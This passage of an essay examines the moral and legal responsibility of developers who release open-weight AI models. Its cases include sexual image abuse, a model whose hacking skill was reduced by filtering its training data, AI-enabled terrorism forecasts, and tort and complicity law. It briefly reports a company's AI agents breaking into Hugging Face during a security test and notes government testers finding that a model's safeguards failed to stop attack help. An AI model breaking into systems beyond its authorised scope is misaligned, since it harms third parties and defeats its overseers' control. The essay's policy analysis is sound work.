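The reported precautions also don't match the results well. Mochi 1's developer mentioned no precautions, yet its model has one of the lowest shares of sexual content. Alibaba said in one sentence that it had filtered Wan's training data, but didn't explain how. The comparison of the ten families is therefore weak evidence that precautions reduce abuse. The three generations of Stable Diffusion are better evidence because they all came from one company.

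A model's popularity is a poor excuse for failing to prevent its misuse. A company that expects nearly everybody to use its model should also expect abusers to use it, and the benefit of a good filter grows with the number of users.

### How much a precaution has to achieve

Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering a model is useful even though anyone determined enough can teach it what its developer left out, because many abusers aren't that determined. A substantial share of them are teenagers with little technical skill. The researchers compare the problem with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though people could still find the material if they tried.

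The comparison with piracy is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no lawful way to get a fake nude of a classmate. Someone whose model won't make one may give up or look for another model. But a precaution can be worth taking even if it doesn't stop everyone. Filtering also leaves fewer people able to make the image on a whim, and some teenagers probably act only on a whim.

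Better precautions may become available. Researchers have published a method that removes an image model's ability to make sexual content. The removal withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training, and the model could still learn harmless subjects. Other such methods have proved fragile. As these methods improve, developers will find it harder to claim that they had no workable precaution, so a release that was excusable in 2022 might not be in 2027.

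Precautions after publication are much less reliable. In May 2025 the model-sharing site banned models that imitate real people, following new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of them and posted them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The hosts are still responsible, since they could have acted faster, but a releaser should not rely on others to remove harmful models after publication.

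### Moonshot's partial precaution against hacking

By autumn 2026, developers of strong coding models could not treat criminal hacking as a new kind of misuse. Moonshot also had a more specific warning about its model Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that K3 was better at attacking software than an earlier leading open model, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The official notice of the test, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes the publication of K3's weights as still to come.

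Moonshot did take a precaution with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

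Moonshot can look careful or careless depending on how one describes these results. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed fewer than 10 of the roughly 57 percentage points that the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. Moonshot therefore published a model more than twice as good at this kind of attack as that predecessor, which had already worried government testers.

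Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its own measure it succeeded, because an open model from the rival Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. This defence rests on how little the release added to existing models, and it leaves open whether Moonshot could have filtered more. K3.1 Pro still scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a general coding test, so filtering did not obviously ruin it for programmers. Without a coding score for the unfiltered version, nobody outside the company can tell how much the filtering reduced the model's usefulness, or what stricter filtering would have done.

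Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing its model's hacking ability frank, and unusual for a product launch. Moonshot will find it harder to plead ignorance because it has published evidence that its model is good at breaking into software. But it would be perverse to blame Moonshot more than a developer that never tested its model. That developer doesn't know only because it chose not to test, and any careful developer of a strong coding model would have tested.

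The coding company in the hacking case should get credit for a similar cut, but only for the attacks that the cut could be expected to prevent. If managers know that their model can still do four-fifths of what worried them, they have to justify releasing that model, and it isn't enough to point to the more dangerous one they kept private. They also have to consider that other people can remove an open model's safeguards.

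### Terrorism and the Belfer predictions

Terrorism is harder for releasers to foresee because they have few past cases to learn from. In October 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee and others. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask which mistakes led to it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack might happen.

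In an interview for Pazzanese's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined a major event as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expected the attackers in such an event to have used either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model.

Dated predictions are useful for judging blame because they were made without hindsight. If an attack follows a route that the paper described, a developer that made the relevant mistakes after 15 October 2026 will struggle to call it unforeseeable. If the attack happens in a quite different way, the developer will have a better defence, since even specialists who were looking for the danger missed it.

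Casper's prediction about the type of model is too broad to help releasers much. It would be wrong only if the attackers had used a closed model with good safeguards, and few people will call a closed model's safeguards good after it has helped kill 50 people. A more useful prediction would identify a particular ability of the model and a precaution that would have made the attack harder.

Showing how a harm could happen does not show that it is likely. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes combining detailed scenarios with estimates of risk, considers the worry that AI could give people who want to make a biological weapon the skills that almost all of them now lack. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects subtler effects, such as making propaganda, recruitment and planning easier. A releaser can reasonably point to this disagreement. But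 when the possible harm is mass death, even a small probability can justify expensive precautions, so uncertainty among experts is a reason to test a model rather than assume it is safe.

Tests and former terrorists' accounts give releasers of open models some warning of what terrorists are likely to try, even when the models involved are closed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study in which almost a third of AI models' answers gave meaningful help to someone preparing a terrorist act. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) says the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots, all closed, had produced viable plans for attacks. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram also told Juelich that they had begun using AI years earlier.

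Proof that a particular model led to a particular attack is much scarcer. Breaking Defense (2026) links two of the most cited cases, a bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a school shooting in Canada in February 2026, to ChatGPT, though the shooter's use of it is only alleged. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* discusses a Montreal teenager whom police suspected of planning a school attack with some help from AI, but most details remain secret. None of these cases shows that an open-weight model enabled an attack, or that the attackers would have failed without AI.

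This lack of proof matters more for holding a releaser responsible for a particular attack than for judging the release itself. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd acts recklessly even if investigators never match the bullet to a victim, and a developer can likewise be reckless in publishing a model that it found to be dangerous in its own tests.

### When a harm was unforeseeable

Suppose burglars discover that the image company's model can work out the exact shape of a door key from a blurred holiday photograph. The company would have a strong case that the resulting burglaries were unforeseeable if no earlier model could do this, no researcher had suggested it, and nothing in the model's training or advertised uses pointed towards it.

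The company would also need to show that reasonable tests had not revealed the ability. Those tests should cover altered versions of the model, since the company knows that people will alter it. If the company tested nothing, the lack of warnings in its files proves very little. If one tester reported the trick with the keys and a manager ignored the report, the company could have foreseen the burglaries, even if everyone else was surprised.

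An outside panel could help correct for hindsight. Its members would see the evidence that the company had, or should have gathered, before the release, but would not know what happened afterwards. They would list the misuses they expected, with rough probabilities. The company could fairly say that it was not careless to miss the copying of keys if several independent panels never mentioned it, but not if most of them did. The panels would need members who had not read about the burglaries. Such people would be hard to find after a famous case, so it would be better to record these forecasts before every major release.

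A harm can also be foreseeable in kind but not in scale. The panels might have expected a few hundred abusive pictures from a model that produced a million. The company would be to blame for failing to take the precautions that a few hundred pictures justified, but would have some excuse for not taking more expensive ones. It could not use that excuse for its next model, because by then it would know the scale of the harm.

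## Does the moral duty go further than the law can enforce?

Suppose every outside panel agrees that the coding company should have expected criminals to attack hospitals with its model, and that a cheap precaution would have stopped the ransom gang. The hospital could still lose in court, but that would not show that the company had behaved well. The hospital might be unable to prove which model the gang used, or a judge might rule that the company had no legal duty to protect it from criminals.

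### Carelessness and other people's crimes

The hospital would probably sue for negligence, the general legal claim for harm caused by carelessness. According to an article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, a victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Each point must be shown to be more likely true than not.

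A criminal's intervention doesn't automatically defeat such a claim. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, says conduct can be careless because of what it foreseeably lets other people do. The employee who left his keys in the bulldozer could be negligent on this basis.

However, judges often stop these claims before they reach a jury. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the Restatement's examples of an eye-catching roadside display that may distract drivers and a shop that sells guns or cars and can expect some customers to misuse them. The Restatement advises judges to first consider whether allowing such lawsuits would be good public policy. Courts have ruled, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check that their customers have valid driving licences. A judge could similarly rule that a company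 that publishes a useful coding model owes no duty to the victims of hackers who use it.

Ramakrishnan thinks it is unsettled how much liability developers should face for misuse. Some people in the industry seem to think developers should face none, which he calls indefensible. But he also opposes strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay however careful it had been. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. It is hard to believe that the developer should have to pay just because the model taught programming well. Much of the benefit of such a model goes to people who pay the developer nothing, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might withhold models that do more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can consider whether the release was justified, which is also the test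 under most of the moral views.

Negligence law also most readily compensates physical harm. A patient who got worse because an ambulance had to turn away would have a more straightforward claim than a hospital that lost money, and the woman in the image case might struggle to recover anything for humiliation alone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to compensate more economic and emotional injuries, but only where the model itself behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. His proposal would not clearly help the woman, because the wrongdoer was her colleague rather than the model. This obstacle to her claim has nothing to do with how careful the image company was.

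### What counts as aiding a wrongdoer

A victim could instead accuse the releaser of aiding the wrong, but three recent US Supreme Court decisions suggest that such a claim would be hard to win.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group much like any other user, and the complaint did not show that they had consciously taken part in the attack.

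In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that the companies were accomplices to illegal sales. The court, again unanimous, held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because knowing that some dealers would break the law and failing to stop them did not make the companies accomplices.

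The third decision, *Cox v. Sony*, came in March 2026 and concerned an internet provider whose customers had infringed copyright. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court overturned a billion-dollar verdict against the provider. A provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the provider won because it had done neither and internet access has substantial lawful uses.

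These cases involved different areas of law, and none was about AI. But if courts reason about open weights in the same way, the coding company is unlikely to be found liable for aiding the ransom gang. The image company is probably safe as well, even though its managers read their testers' warnings, because its model has many lawful uses and they did not encourage abuse. Someone who posts an add-on file for making sexual pictures of a named woman has a much weaker defense, because the file is designed for that abuse.

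The court's approach is close to Kutz's principle that people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in. Lepora and Goodin require much less, since they think a knowing contribution is enough for complicity. If they are right, American courts would clear some releasers who are morally complicit. The victims of those releasers could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent to harm.

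### Proof, distance and money

Even a victim with a good legal argument may lack evidence. Suppose investigators establish that the gang used one of three open models, each equally likely, but cannot tell which. The chance that it used the coding company's model is one in three, and the hospital must show that the chance is more than one in two. The hospital would lose on this point against all three developers, even if all of them had been careless.

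The hospital might also win and collect nothing. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies, and an American judgment is worth little against a company with no property in the United States. The people who strip out safeguards are often anonymous. Choi (2025) accepts in *Tainted Source Code*, an article about open-source software, that many contributors are "judgment-proof", meaning that they have no assets or that no court can reach them.

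A developer's lack of money weakens deterrence as well as compensation. Suppose a small developer has $10 million in assets and its model has a 1% chance of leading to $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If it cares only about its own losses, it will not spend $200,000 on a precaution that would remove the whole risk.

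Recent state laws on advanced AI leave most of these problems in place. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the news site The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Ramakrishnan notes that both laws require developers to disclose their precautions against the misuse of highly dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack critical infrastructure. A victim's lawyer might use these disclosures to show what a company knew. But the laws mainly cover disclosure and reporting about catastrophic risks, so they would do little for the woman in the image case.

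California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may not settle much about open weights. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case arose from a July incident in which the company's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. No human wrongdoer came between OpenAI and the break-in, and the agents were running under the company's control. A ruling against OpenAI therefore wouldn't by itself defeat either of a releaser's main defences, which are that somebody else chose to do the harm and that the releaser could no longer intervene.

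### Whether giving a model away avoids liability

Under ordinary tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, people who give things away still have to take reasonable care, even when the gift benefits the public. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) disputes the common assumption that the label "open source" brings automatic immunity. He traces this assumption to an old doctrine, since discredited by the courts, that protected charities from lawsuits.

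Choi's earlier article gives the history behind this argument. When infected blood made patients ill, nearly every American state protected blood banks and hospitals from strict liability because transfusions were essential and no test could guarantee safe blood. Patients could still sue for negligence. A federal law gave food donors more protection, but not complete immunity. Choi concludes that people who donate code should also be open to negligence claims, with an exemption for genuine academic research.

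Other writers agree that no special statute is necessary. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes tort liability as always present in the background. Wu argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that a provider should not automatically escape liability when a user's conduct directly caused the harm. The European Union's product liability rules, which don't require proof of fault, exempt free and open-source software only if it is supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service might not qualify.

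Choi is convincing about gifts, so the gap between law and morality is smaller than many releasers suppose. But his comparison with blood answers only the defence that the model was free. Releasers can still say that somebody else did the harm, because an open model usually harms a third person when the recipient misuses it. Infected blood harms the recipient without anyone deciding to do wrong. A right to sue may also have little practical effect. Choi cites a 2006 finding that nobody had documented a lawsuit against a food donor.

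### Limits of practice and limits of principle

Some of the law's limits plainly don't affect what a releaser owes. A company is no less to blame because its offices are in another country, the gang that used its model erased the evidence, or the company has no money. If those obstacles disappeared, almost everyone would want the victim to win the lawsuit.

Other limits on legal liability would remain even if the evidence were perfect and every defendant could pay damages. Courts restrict liability for other people's crimes partly because people need to know in advance what the law allows. If suppliers had to pay for every crime they could foresee, shopkeepers would not know which sales might make them liable. Such a rule would also greatly restrict people's liberty, since nearly anything useful can help a criminal.

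Blomberg thinks Stringer is fully to blame for the killing when he tells Omar the truth about who murdered his partner. But he accepts that a legal rule protecting people like Stringer may be good policy, because courts have to judge such cases afterwards and from the outside. In a variant, Stringer frames an innocent Mouzone with forged evidence, and Omar kills him. Blomberg notes that an American court could then convict Stringer of instigating murder. The deception is good evidence that he wanted and expected the death. A true statement is much weaker evidence, and it would be dangerous to convict people of murder for telling the truth whenever a jury suspected their motives.

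None of this makes Stringer less to blame, because his blame depends on what he knew and wanted rather than on what others can prove. The same is true of the image company's managers, who know what their testers told them. But a journalist with no evidence of the testers' warnings should not accuse the managers of ignoring them, even if they did.

Certainty and liberty are also weaker reasons against criticism than against lawsuits. The woman can tell the managers that they behaved badly without threatening anyone's freedom to publish software. But some of the reasons courts give also apply to morality, so a company that wins in court has to look at why it won before claiming it did nothing wrong. If a judge protects the coding company because its model prevents more attacks than it enables, that fact may also justify the release morally. But if the judge protects it only because juries couldn't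 feasibly examine every release, the company may still have been reckless to release the model.

### What a releaser owes beyond the law

Before release, the moral duty is mostly to show restraint by testing the model, taking precautions in proportion to the danger and sometimes keeping the weights private. The law can discourage part of this. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their models. If a test report predicted an attack on a hospital, for example, the hospital's lawyers could use it as evidence against the developer. A developer that avoids testing for this reason may be safer in court, but it is no less morally to blame.

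A releaser may have to answer to the victims of a harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". He defends it with Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something doesn't disappear when a person fails to do it. A parent who doesn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, if that is impossible, make it up to them another way. Likewise, someone who had a duty to guard against a harm, and contributed to it anyway, should do the next best thing.

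For Kiener's lorry driver, the next best thing includes acknowledging his part and describing the care he took. He owes the child's parents this even if they already know he was careful, because they may need to hear it from him.

If this is right, the coding company owes the hospital an answer from somebody who worked on the model, not just a press release about safety. When thousands of people have suffered, as they might in the image case, a company can't meet each of them, but it could publish a detailed account and reply to those who write.

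Kiener focuses mainly on answering, but the idea of the next best thing also supports warning others and helping to repair the damage. If the attack shows that the model is good at exploiting a certain kind of flaw, the company should tell other hospitals and the makers of the affected software. It should also publish a corrected model, and it could lend engineers to the hospital or pay towards the recovery. A reckless company owes a large contribution, while one that did everything right may owe only an explanation and whatever help it can easily give.

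In practice, too many people may have to answer for the same harm. Kiener points out that victims cannot question everyone who contributed, and that it seems unjust to pick out a few arbitrarily. The hospital might have to question a developer, several adapters and a hosting site. He suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those with the most responsibility first, and that people can also volunteer to answer. A releaser is a good candidate to approach because it is usually easier to find than an anonymous adapter and knows more about the model. On this view, rivals with similar unpublished models don't have to answer, because they contributed nothing to the attack.

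Answering to victims does little to change the conditions that produced the harm. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility also includes a continuing, shared task. She draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops. Young thought liability was poorly suited to injustices that arise from many people's ordinary conduct, because each person can plead ignorance, blame an employer or point to competition. She therefore held that everyone who takes part in such a process should help change it, according to their position and power.

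Buddeberg applies this to AI in general, and especially to the badly paid workers who prepare training data. The idea also fits the trade in sexual images, in which model developers, hosts and app makers all play a part. Because it is vague about who should do what, it is a poor basis for blaming anyone in particular. But it explains why a careful releaser should do more than look after its own model. The releaser could, for example, share its filtering methods and press for rules that bind its competitors.

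### Duties that nobody enforces

Some people will object that a duty without enforcement burdens only the conscientious. An image company that spends money on filtering loses users who wanted nudity to a competitor that ignores the duty, and the abuse continues.

Buddeberg would reply that the duty to combat an injustice does not depend mainly on how likely one is to succeed. That is true of some duties, such as the duty not to sell a gun to a known murderer even if the next shop will. Buddeberg's claim is less persuasive when restraint requires a great sacrifice and prevents nothing, since on Barry and Øverland's view, how much someone must give up to avoid a harm affects how much morality can demand.

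The objection is much weaker against duties that take little money or effort. A company won't go out of business by testing its model, answering a victim's letter or warning a hospital. When restraint really would give the whole market to a careless rival, the objection is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't show that the rival has done nothing wrong.

Another worry is that a student who publishes a model cannot afford the testers, lawyers and department for victims that a large company can. Buddeberg has a better reply here, because she holds that responsibility varies with people's power to act. Kiener similarly fits duties to a person's role and the skills they have or ought to have. The student does not need to run a laboratory, but should use whatever free tests exist and ask for help if the results look alarming.

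Being small excuses a developer only up to a point. A small firm that can't afford to store explosives safely should not store them, and a small developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous may have to leave publication to someone who can. Some of the worst releases would also be the easiest to avoid. For example, a person needs no money to refrain from posting an add-on file for making sexual pictures of a classmate.

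Small teams can also act responsibly after publication. Choi recounts that the researchers behind TinyImages, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology collection of pictures widely used to train image recognition systems, took it down after discovering troubling flaws. They could not recall existing copies, but they stopped supplying new ones and explained why.

### Professional norms and hosts

Much of the duty could have some force without a court to enforce it. Engineers can refuse to work on a reckless release, and large customers can insist on seeing a developer's tests. Publicity also matters, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that a lawsuit deters a company more through the damage to its reputation than through the money it has to pay. A foreign developer that ignores an American judgment may still care what American customers think.

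However, a profession can set its own norms too low. Choi describes how many courts judged blood banks by their industry's customs, so a bank that did what other banks did had a complete defence. A cheap way of removing hepatitis B from plasma existed by the end of the 1960s, but the industry didn't commonly use it until the early 1980s. Some courts later allowed juries to find the whole industry careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by operating without a working radio receiver. Many other tugs had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Similarly, the fact that no other developer tests image models for abuse is a poor defence for a developer that doesn't.

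Hosts could do more than professional bodies because most releasers want their models to be easy to find. Choi proposes that sites that host code should have their own duty of care. They could verify contributors' identities and scan what people upload. The same approach to models would make it harder to post abusive add-ons anonymously and would give victims someone to contact. Choi accepts that people could still publish elsewhere, but fewer users would find their work. The main danger is that hosts would remove lawful models to protect themselves, so they would need published standards and a way for releasers to appeal.

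### What would narrow the gap

The best time to enforce a releaser's duty is before publication, while the developer still controls the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that American export controls on AI can still work after developers have lost that control, but only at the right chokepoints. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to check that developers are properly investigating and reducing risks, because lawsuits after the event are not enough. For open weights, this could mean independently testing any model with dangerous abilities before anyone can download it. Small developers could use a publicly funded testing service.

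Developers should also have to keep their test results and their reasons for publishing. To make honesty less risky, a legislature could give some legal protection to developers that promptly report a danger and act on it, while keeping those that conceal one fully liable. Hosts could record who uploaded each model and which earlier model it came from. These records would help investigators trace a model file found on a gang's computers, though they wouldn't identify which model the gang had run there.

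A compensation fund could help victims who can't prove which model a wrongdoer used. Developers, hosts and businesses that profit from open models could pay into it, and victims would only have to prove that someone used an AI model to harm them. The fund would need to charge careless developers more, or the other contributors would end up paying for their carelessness. The fund also couldn't get the woman in the image case an honest explanation from the managers who read the warning. Even a court that orders them to testify cannot make them admit that they owed her more care.
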